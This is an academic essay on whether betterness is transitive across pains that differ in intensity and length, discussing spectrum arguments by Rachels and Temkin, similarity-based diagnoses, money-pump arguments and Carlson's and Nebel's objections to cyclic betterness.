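Their example has three options, which could be job applicants scored for intelligence and experience. Scores count as similar if they differ by at most one point, and the rule for the last stage is to choose the more intelligent applicant.

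| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 4 | 2 |

Applicants x and y are similar in intelligence but not in experience, so the employer ignores intelligence and prefers x. For the same reason, the employer prefers y to z. But x and z are two points apart in intelligence and four in experience, so they aren't similar in either respect. The last rule applies, and the employer prefers z to x, which completes a cycle.

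The pains in Rachels's example fit this pattern. Neighbouring pains are similar in intensity, so people judge them by length and find the longer one worse. The pains at the two ends of the sequence aren't similar in intensity or length, and people judge them by intensity.

The shortcut is often sensible, because it saves people from weighing unlike things against each other and most situations aren't designed to exploit its weaknesses. But when Tversky showed people that their choices had gone in a circle, they typically thought they had made a mistake. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest correcting such mistakes by comparing every option with the same baseline. For the headaches, we could ask how many minutes of J's migraine would be as bad as each of the others. The answer for J itself is five, and for R it is five or fewer if R isn't worse than J, so the number can't go up at every one of the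 eight steps. But a method that gives each headache a number will produce a transitive ranking whether or not "better than" is transitive. Voorhoeve and Binmore recommend checking the results against other baselines and against direct comparisons, which would help, but a person who disagreed with the numbers would still have to decide which judgements to believe.

People may also give too little weight to length when they compare the two ends. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman 1993) reports an experiment in which people judged how bad an episode of discomfort had been for someone else, using ratings from 0 to 10 that the sufferer had supposedly made every five minutes. The worst and last ratings together accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in their judgements, and adding the episode's length accounted for only another 3 per cent. If people neglect length like this when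 they compare A with Z, or J with R, they will underestimate how bad the long mild pain is.

In *Vaulting Intuition*, Voorhoeve (2013) claims only that we have reason to distrust at least one of the judgements, whether about neighbouring cases or about the two ends of the sequence. He doesn't say which headache comparison we should give up.

Temkin replies by asking whether Voorhoeve would really choose four years of pain at −596 over two years at −597. Voorhoeve answers that a sequence with such tiny steps would last longer than the age of the universe, and that we can be even moderately confident only about sequences that fit into roughly a normal lifetime. He cites the philosopher David Lewis, who doubted that someone with a psychology like ours could remain the same person for as long as Methuselah. A shorter sequence needs bigger steps, so people could more easily give too little weight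 to a drop in intensity.

Temkin had suggested that seven small steps might be enough to get from a year of torture to 128 years of a mosquito bite, just as seven steps of two inches lead from a very short man to a very tall one. Voorhoeve points out that Temkin gives no reason to think pain works like height, and complains that he never describes a clear sequence of the right kind. But Rachels had described one that lasts a day at most. Voorhoeve's diagnosis is most plausible for the headaches, since each step reduces the intensity considerably and only about doubles the length. It is much less plausible for A and B, because even someone who deliberately thinks about the difference in intensity will hardly accept 99 more years of near-agony in exchange for it.

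The shortcut is also hard to tell apart from Rachels's own theory. He thinks that differences in intensity become disproportionately important once they are large enough, and this view predicts the same judgements. To show that the judgements are mistakes, Voorhoeve needs a case where the shortcut gives an answer that we know on other grounds to be wrong.

### An experiment on similarity

Voorhoeve, Stefansson and Wallace (2018), in *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, looked for such a case in healthcare. They recruited 82 people in London, nearly three-quarters of them students, and asked which of two groups of patients the National Health Service should treat. Treatment would restore everyone in the chosen group to perfect health, scored as 1 on a well-being scale where 0 is death. Participants made each of sixteen choices three times, in random order. The researchers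 left out three people who failed a basic attention test.

Five of the groups formed a sequence:

| Patients | Well-being if untreated | Gain per patient | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.40 |
| 27 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 2.43 |
| 19 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 2.47 |
| 15 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 2.55 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 2.64 |

Each group is smaller and worse off than the one above it, and treating it does slightly more good in total. All the standard theories of justice therefore favour the lower of any two groups, whether they are based on total well-being, equality or priority for the worst off. But the gains per patient look similar in neighbouring groups, while the group sizes clearly differ, so the shortcut favours the larger group.

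As the researchers predicted, 58 per cent of participants favoured the 48 patients over the 27, and 54 per cent favoured the 27 over the 19. Only 42 per cent favoured the 48 over the 19, so majority votes would have been intransitive. Individuals were intransitive too. About 35 per cent made intransitive choices of the kind the shortcut predicts, and 5 per cent made intransitive choices of other kinds. Random slips should have produced the two groups equally often. The shortcut best described 41.8 per cent of participants, slightly more than a rule of always helping the worse off did. One participant said they chose the 48 because it helped 21 more people and the difference in severity was only 0.04.

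This is good evidence that the shortcut affects moral choices and can lead people to answers that no standard theory supports. It is weaker evidence about pains within one life. Voorhoeve and colleagues extend their doubts to Rachels's and Temkin's cases in a note, but they didn't test any choices about the length and intensity of pain. In the sequence about patients, the larger group was the wrong choice on every standard theory, and the totals were so close that ignoring a small difference in benefit could change the answer. In Rachels's sequence, B lasts a hundred times as long as A, and multiplying intensity by length supports his judgement that B is far worse. The shortcut may well explain how people reach that judgement, but they would also reach it by multiplying.

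### Pummer's argument without transitivity

Pummer argues that the judgements are implausible when taken together, even if we set transitivity aside. The Duration principle appeals to people because it would be strange if a slight difference in intensity could outweigh any difference in length. Pummer calls this strange view Hypersensitivity, and thinks anyone who rejects it when comparing two neighbouring pains should also reject it when comparing each of them with a third.

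Suppose that M is worse than A. Then a pain slightly milder than M should also be worse than A if it lasts long enough. If extra length can make up for the drop in intensity when we compare the milder pain with M, it is hard to see why it couldn't when we compare both pains with A.

This is the repeated step in the hidden sorites that Thomas found. Three years of agony are worse than one, and repeating the step from there leads to the conclusion that some pain at Z's intensity is worse than A, which contradicts Lexicality. Pummer supports the step without appealing to transitivity, by asking us to treat similar comparisons alike.

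Rachels therefore can't avoid Hypersensitivity by giving up transitivity. His list must include an intensity at which a long enough pain would be worse than A, while a slightly milder pain would not be, however long it lasted. His cycle of three headaches has a similar feature, since P is preferable to J but O isn't, although P is only somewhat milder than O and lasts twice as long.

One could object that Pummer's extra claim sounds right only to people who already believe in transitivity. Pummer replies that the claim is logically weaker than transitivity, since it covers only pains that are slightly milder and much longer, and that many people who doubted transitivity in general would still find it plausible. Another objection draws on Temkin's Essentially Comparative View, on which different things can matter in different comparisons. Pummer answers that Temkin finds transitivity plausible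 despite defending that view, and can find this claim plausible for the same reason. That answer works less well against Rachels, who rejects transitivity outright and could reject Pummer's claim along with it, though Rachels would still have to accept the sudden change somewhere on his list.

Pummer doesn't say which judgement we should give up, and thinks every way out is unattractive. We could deny the Duration principle by saying that extra length matters less and less, up to a limit. Against this, Pummer borrows an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose that if a coin lands heads you die at once, and if it lands tails you suffer for a very long time and then die. Someone offers you a candy bar before you die on heads, in exchange for much longer suffering on tails. If the badness of extra suffering has a limit, then once the original period is long enough you should accept,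 no matter how much longer the suffering becomes. We could instead say that a slight drop in intensity can outweigh any extra length, but this is Hypersensitivity, which almost everyone wants to avoid.

Pummer thinks we should be open to the remaining option, which is Broome's. Everyone who understands "bald" would agree that it applies to a man whose only hair is a dense ponytail growing from one square inch of scalp. But many people who understand "worse" accept that a hangnail could be worse than torture if it lasted long enough.

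## Money pumps and other costs of cyclic betterness

Suppose Rachels is right about every comparison, so that A is better than B, B is better than C, and so on down to Z, which is better than A. Then no one can number the pains so that better ones always get higher numbers. A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and so on, which makes A's higher than Z's. But Z is better than A, so Z's number would also have to be higher than A's. Even Rachels's more modest claim, that Z isn't worse than A, rules out such numbers, because if A's number were higher, A would be better.

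Economists call an assignment of numbers like this a utility function. In expected utility theory, a rational person ranks results that are certain by their utility, and risky options by the average utility of their possible results, weighted by probability. Someone who always preferred the better of two pains would therefore violate the theory even when no risk was involved. We could still assign each pair of pains a number for how much better one is than the other, and those numbers could form a cycle, but we couldn't use them to say how bad any one pain is on its own.

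Rachels accepts this and concludes that value itself can't be precisely quantified, although philosophers often write as if it could, for instance when they mention "average utility" or "more value". Many of them treat pleasure and pain as the clearest case of measurable value, so he thinks other kinds of value are now less likely to be measurable.

### Twenty-six fees

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. A person facing Z should be willing to pay a small fee to exchange it for Y, which is better. She should then pay to exchange Y for X, and so on. After 25 trades she has A, the year of agony. Z is better than A, so she pays for a 26th trade. She has now paid 26 fees to end up with Z again, and the exploiter can repeat the cycle.

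Rachels's cycle of three headaches allows a money pump with only three trades. J is better than M, M is better than P, and P is better than J. Someone who starts with P pays to exchange it for M, then for J, then for P again. The final trade requires P to be better than J. If P were merely not worse than J, perhaps because they were incommensurate in Handfield's sense, she could stop at J.

In the dissertation, Rachels replies that a rational and well-informed person won't always prefer what is better. If J and M were the only headaches relevant to her choice, she would prefer J, and she would likewise prefer the better headache in each of the other pairs. But when all three are available, the presence of one can affect which of the other two she should prefer. She may start with J and refuse to trade it for P, even though she knows that P is better.

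He considers two possibilities. There might be special reasons to choose one of the headaches. Then an exploiter could take her money only until she reached that one. If there are no such reasons, all the choices would be equally wise, even though the headaches wouldn't be equally bad, and she would keep the headache she has rather than pay a quarter for a better one.

This reply separates the claim that "better than" is transitive from the claim that a rational person's preferences are. The money pump is an argument about preferences, and *Sources of transitivity* (2022) describes it as the leading argument in economics and decision theory for requiring preferences to be transitive. To reach a conclusion about betterness, we must also assume that a rational person always prefers the better of two options, whatever else is available. Rachels rejects this assumption. He can agree that nobody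 should have the preferences the exploiter relies on and still believe that betterness is cyclic.

### Seeing the offers coming

Even a person with fixed cyclic preferences can escape the simplest money pump by thinking ahead. Suppose she starts with J and knows that an exploiter will offer her P for J, then M for P, then J for M plus a small fee. She would accept the last offer, since J is better than M even after the fee. Accepting M would therefore leave her with J minus the fee, which is worse than keeping P. So she trades J for P and stops, paying nothing.

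The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz once thought that foresight would always protect people in this way, but in 1997 he found a money pump that works even on people with foresight. The pump in *Money Pump with Foresight* has three rounds, and the exploiter only has to repeat any refused offer in the next round. In the last round, the person will accept whatever the exploiter offers, because it is always something she prefers to what she has. Refusing earlier would only leave her one trade short of where she would otherwise finish, with something she likes less. She therefore accepts every time and ends up paying for the headache she started with. The proof works for any number of options, so 26 rounds would take her through Rachels's whole alphabet.

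This version assumes that she would still trust herself to choose rationally after refusing an offer she should have accepted. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, remove that weakness by making every acceptance final. In Rachels's case, the person starts with A, and the exploiter first asks her to pay a small fee to keep it. If she refuses, the exploiter offers to exchange A for B, then for C, and so on to Z.

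At the final offer she would take Z, because Z is better than A. Knowing this, she would take Y at the offer before, because Y is better than Z. The same reasoning applies to each earlier offer, so she knows that she will take B if she refuses to pay the fee. But A is better than B, even with a small fee. She therefore pays to keep a year of agony, though she could have kept it for nothing or waited and taken Z.

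Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets out what this argument assumes. Apart from reasoning backwards from the final choice, the main assumptions are:

- If a person prefers one thing to another, there is some small cost she would accept to get it.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could keep for free.
- What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what could still happen from there.
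- If certain preferences would force a person to be irrational in some possible situation, it is always irrational to have them.

He also assumes that the person's preferences stay the same throughout, and Rachels can challenge this assumption. When the exploiter offers Y, the person can still end up with A, Y or Z. If she reasons backward, she is choosing between Y and Z, because she wouldn't keep A. But Rachels thinks that whether A is available can affect which of Y and Z she should prefer, so she may refuse Y and then take Z. Rachels can say this and still accept that only outcomes that are still possible matter.

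In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty avoids backward reasoning. He imagines someone who has a pint each of three flavours of ice cream and can pay to trade them one at a time. Each trade gives her a flavour she prefers, whatever she does about the others, so she accepts all three and ends up with the same three flavours and less money. Dougherty admits that this works only if her preference between two flavours doesn't depend on what else she has. Rachels needn't accept the equivalent assumption about someone who faces several headaches.

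### A draw for three headaches

Another of Gustafsson's money pumps is harder for Rachels to answer. In a version adapted to headaches, a draw will give someone J, M or P, each with a probability of one third. Before the draw, an exploiter offers to leave her alone for $1. If she refuses, the exploiter will wait for the result and then offer her a better headache for $2.

| Result of the draw | Headache on offer for $2 |
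|---|---|
| J | P |
| M | J |
| P | M |

She would accept any of these exchanges. So if she refuses to pay the first dollar, she will have an equal chance of each headache and will pay $2. If she pays it, she will have the same chances and pay only $1. She therefore pays it, although she could have kept her place in the draw for nothing by refusing both offers.

Rachels's reply is weaker here. When she decides whether to pay the first dollar, she doesn't have to compare different headaches, because the chances are the same either way. After the draw, only two headaches are still available, so there is no third option to affect her preference. To protect her, Rachels would have to say that a headache can still matter after the draw has ruled it out. But he objected to a similar idea about R and J, arguing that nobody could say which of the endless unavailable headaches should count. He could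 say that only the headaches in the draw count, but it would still be strange to turn down a better headache because of one she might have had if the draw had gone differently.

She could also plan at the start to refuse every offer and stick to the plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson rejects every version of it in the literature, including the simplest, in which a person follows her plan even when she prefers not to. Rabinowicz thinks that resolute choice is possible and often useful, but that rationality doesn't require it, because whether a decision is rational depends on what the person believes and values when she makes it.

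For the same reason, he doubts that being open to exploitation proves someone irrational. He compares such a person to a married couple with shared property. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while the husband prefers z to y. An exploiter can get the wife to pay to exchange x for y, the husband to exchange y for z, and the wife to exchange z for x. The couple lose money, but neither has cyclic preferences or has acted irrationally. One person's decisions at different times may be independent of each other in the same way.

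Gustafsson would answer that a person's rationality shouldn't depend on her luck in never meeting an exploiter. But if P is better than J and the other comparisons are also right, the person in the draw has good reason to make each exchange. The money pump then leaves Rachels with a choice between two views that are unwelcome but consistent with cyclic betterness. He can say that options no longer available may still affect what it is rational to choose, or that a person need not be irrational when she knowingly pays for what she could have kept for free.

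### Choosing from the whole list

Now suppose someone has to choose one of the 26 pains, and nobody is trying to exploit her. Whichever she picks, another is better. For example, L is better than M, and Z is better than A. She can't follow the usual advice to choose the best option, because there isn't one. Nebel calls this kind of problem a "deliberative crisis".

Rachels suggests that we may have special reason to avoid a pain much greater than those in some other option. This would rule out A, since Z is available. Suppose that an earlier pain is better than a later one if they are at most five letters apart, and worse if they are further apart. Suppose also that a pain counts as "much greater" than another if it comes more than five letters before it on the list. Z then rules out everything from A to T. Of the remaining pains, U is the best, because it is better than everything from V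 to Z.

But T is better than U, and she has to pass it up because of Z, which she isn't going to choose either. If someone removed Z from the list, she should switch from U to T. This is what Rachels means when he says preferences can depend on what is available, but it is an odd way to make a decision.

Gustafsson describes a more permissive rule. A person may choose an option unless she prefers some other option both to it and to everything she prefers it to. With the same cut-off of five letters, L rules out A, since L is better than A and better than B to F, the only pains worse than A. The rule excludes A to O and allows the other eleven, P to Z. So people who believe in cycles still have advice to follow, and both rules rule out the agony.

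Horta (2014), in *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View*, argues that rejecting transitivity doesn't solve the problem raised by these sequences, because we still don't know which option to choose from the whole list. In *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology*, he adds that there are several ways to make that choice, none of which depends on whether betterness is transitive. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Horta*, largely agrees that rejecting transitivity is unhelpful, but doesn't see why this should count against the claim that transitivity fails. He says he is looking for the truth, and that it would be an advance to learn that a question has no answer of the kind we hoped for.

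Temkin seems right about this, since making decisions harder is no evidence that a view is false. The practical difficulty may also be smaller than it looks. Temkin reports that Parfit thought a failure of transitivity would lead to scepticism about practical reasoning. Rachels sees no reason to accept this, because exceptions are rare and we can keep transitivity as a rule of thumb. When we can't rely on it, we have to compare options directly, which for a list of 26 means 325 comparisons instead of 25.

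### Making everyone better off

Carlson has a different objection, which doesn't involve choices or trades. Imagine 26 people who are exactly alike in every way that affects their well-being. One has A, another has B, and so on through Z. Now suppose the person with B gets A instead, the person with C gets B, and so on up the list, while the person with A gets Z. If betterness is cyclic in the way Rachels thinks, everyone is now better off. But there is still one person with each pain, and the people are alike in every way that matters here.

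Carlson appeals to two principles. According to Permutation, it makes no difference to general well-being which of these people has which pain. According to Dominance, general well-being has improved if everyone is better off. Together they imply that the new arrangement is both better than the old one and equally good, which is impossible. Anyone who believes in the cycle has to reject Permutation or Dominance. Repeating the move makes the result even stranger, because after 26 rounds everyone has become better off 26 times and has the pain they started with.

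Temkin offers a possible counterexample to a principle like Permutation. A hundred patients have a disease. The first suffers one unit, the second two, and so on up to a hundred. In the alternative, the first patient suffers a hundred units, and everyone else suffers one unit less than before. Temkin sees some reason to prefer the original outcome, because the first patient would lose so much and the others would each gain so little. Carlson replies that the example concerns the claims individuals have on us, while Permutation is only about well-being. The example also gives no reason to doubt Dominance, because the first patient is worse off in the alternative.

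Rachels would have trouble rejecting Permutation anyway. Later in the dissertation, he suggests comparing outcomes that involve several people by imagining one person who has all their experiences in random order. That person would go through the same 26 pains in either arrangement. So Rachels has to reject Dominance. He could do so by denying that a whole must be better if each of its parts is, which is also how he could resist the argument about three seconds of agony. But here the parts are people, and he would have to say that a change can benefit every one of them without improving their well-being overall. Michael Huemer has pressed a related objection about wholes and their parts, and Goodrich (2016), in *Mereological Dominance and the Logic of Better-Than*, considers how opponents of transitivity might answer it.

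### Good lives that are worse than bad ones

Nebel combines pleasures and pains in one sequence of lives. The first life has a year of agony and about 100 million years of mild pleasure. From each life to the next, the pain becomes slightly milder and lasts twice as long, while the pleasure becomes slightly more intense and lasts half as long. The last life has about 34 million years of mild pain and three years of ecstasy.

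The judgements behind Rachels's examples imply that each life is worse than the one before it in both its pain and its pleasure, yet the last life is better than the first in both respects. Someone who accepts those judgements should also think that, given suitable lengths, the first life is bad overall and the last is good, since no amount of mild pleasure could make up for the agony and no amount of mild pain could outweigh the ecstasy.

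Nebel then adds that anything worse than something bad is bad. The first life is bad, so the second is bad, and so on to the last. But the last life is good. This contradiction doesn't depend on transitivity, so rejecting transitivity doesn't remove it. Rachels would have to accept that something can be worse than a bad life without being bad, or deny that any of these lives is good or bad. Nebel finds it absurd to deny that a year of agony is bad.

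Temkin has questioned similar reasoning about hair. Suppose we keep adding hairs to a man's head while spreading them slightly less evenly each time, until there is a bald spot six inches wide. Each change seems to make him hairier, but he ends up bald. Temkin suggests that the standards for being hairy differ from the standards for being hairier than someone else. Nebel doesn't believe the standards could differ so much. If extra hairs can make up for a slightly less even spread when we compare two heads, they should also count when we decide whether one head is hairy.

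Rachels could reply more directly. He describes mild pain by comparing it with unconsciousness, and he could say that a life is bad if it is worse than being unconscious throughout. Nebel's principle would then be that if one life is worse than unconsciousness, and a second life is worse than the first, the second is also worse than unconsciousness. This is an instance of transitivity, and Rachels already rejects transitivity. Nebel considers fixed standards of this kind and still finds the principle obvious, but he concedes he has no decisive argument for it.

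This reply has a drawback. Nebel points out that if outcomes still divided into good and bad ones, people who rejected transitivity would at least know not to choose a bad outcome when a good one was available. Rachels would have to give up even that rule, because somewhere in the sequence a bad life would be followed by a life that isn't bad but is still worse. If we could create only one of those two people, it would be better to create the one with the bad life.
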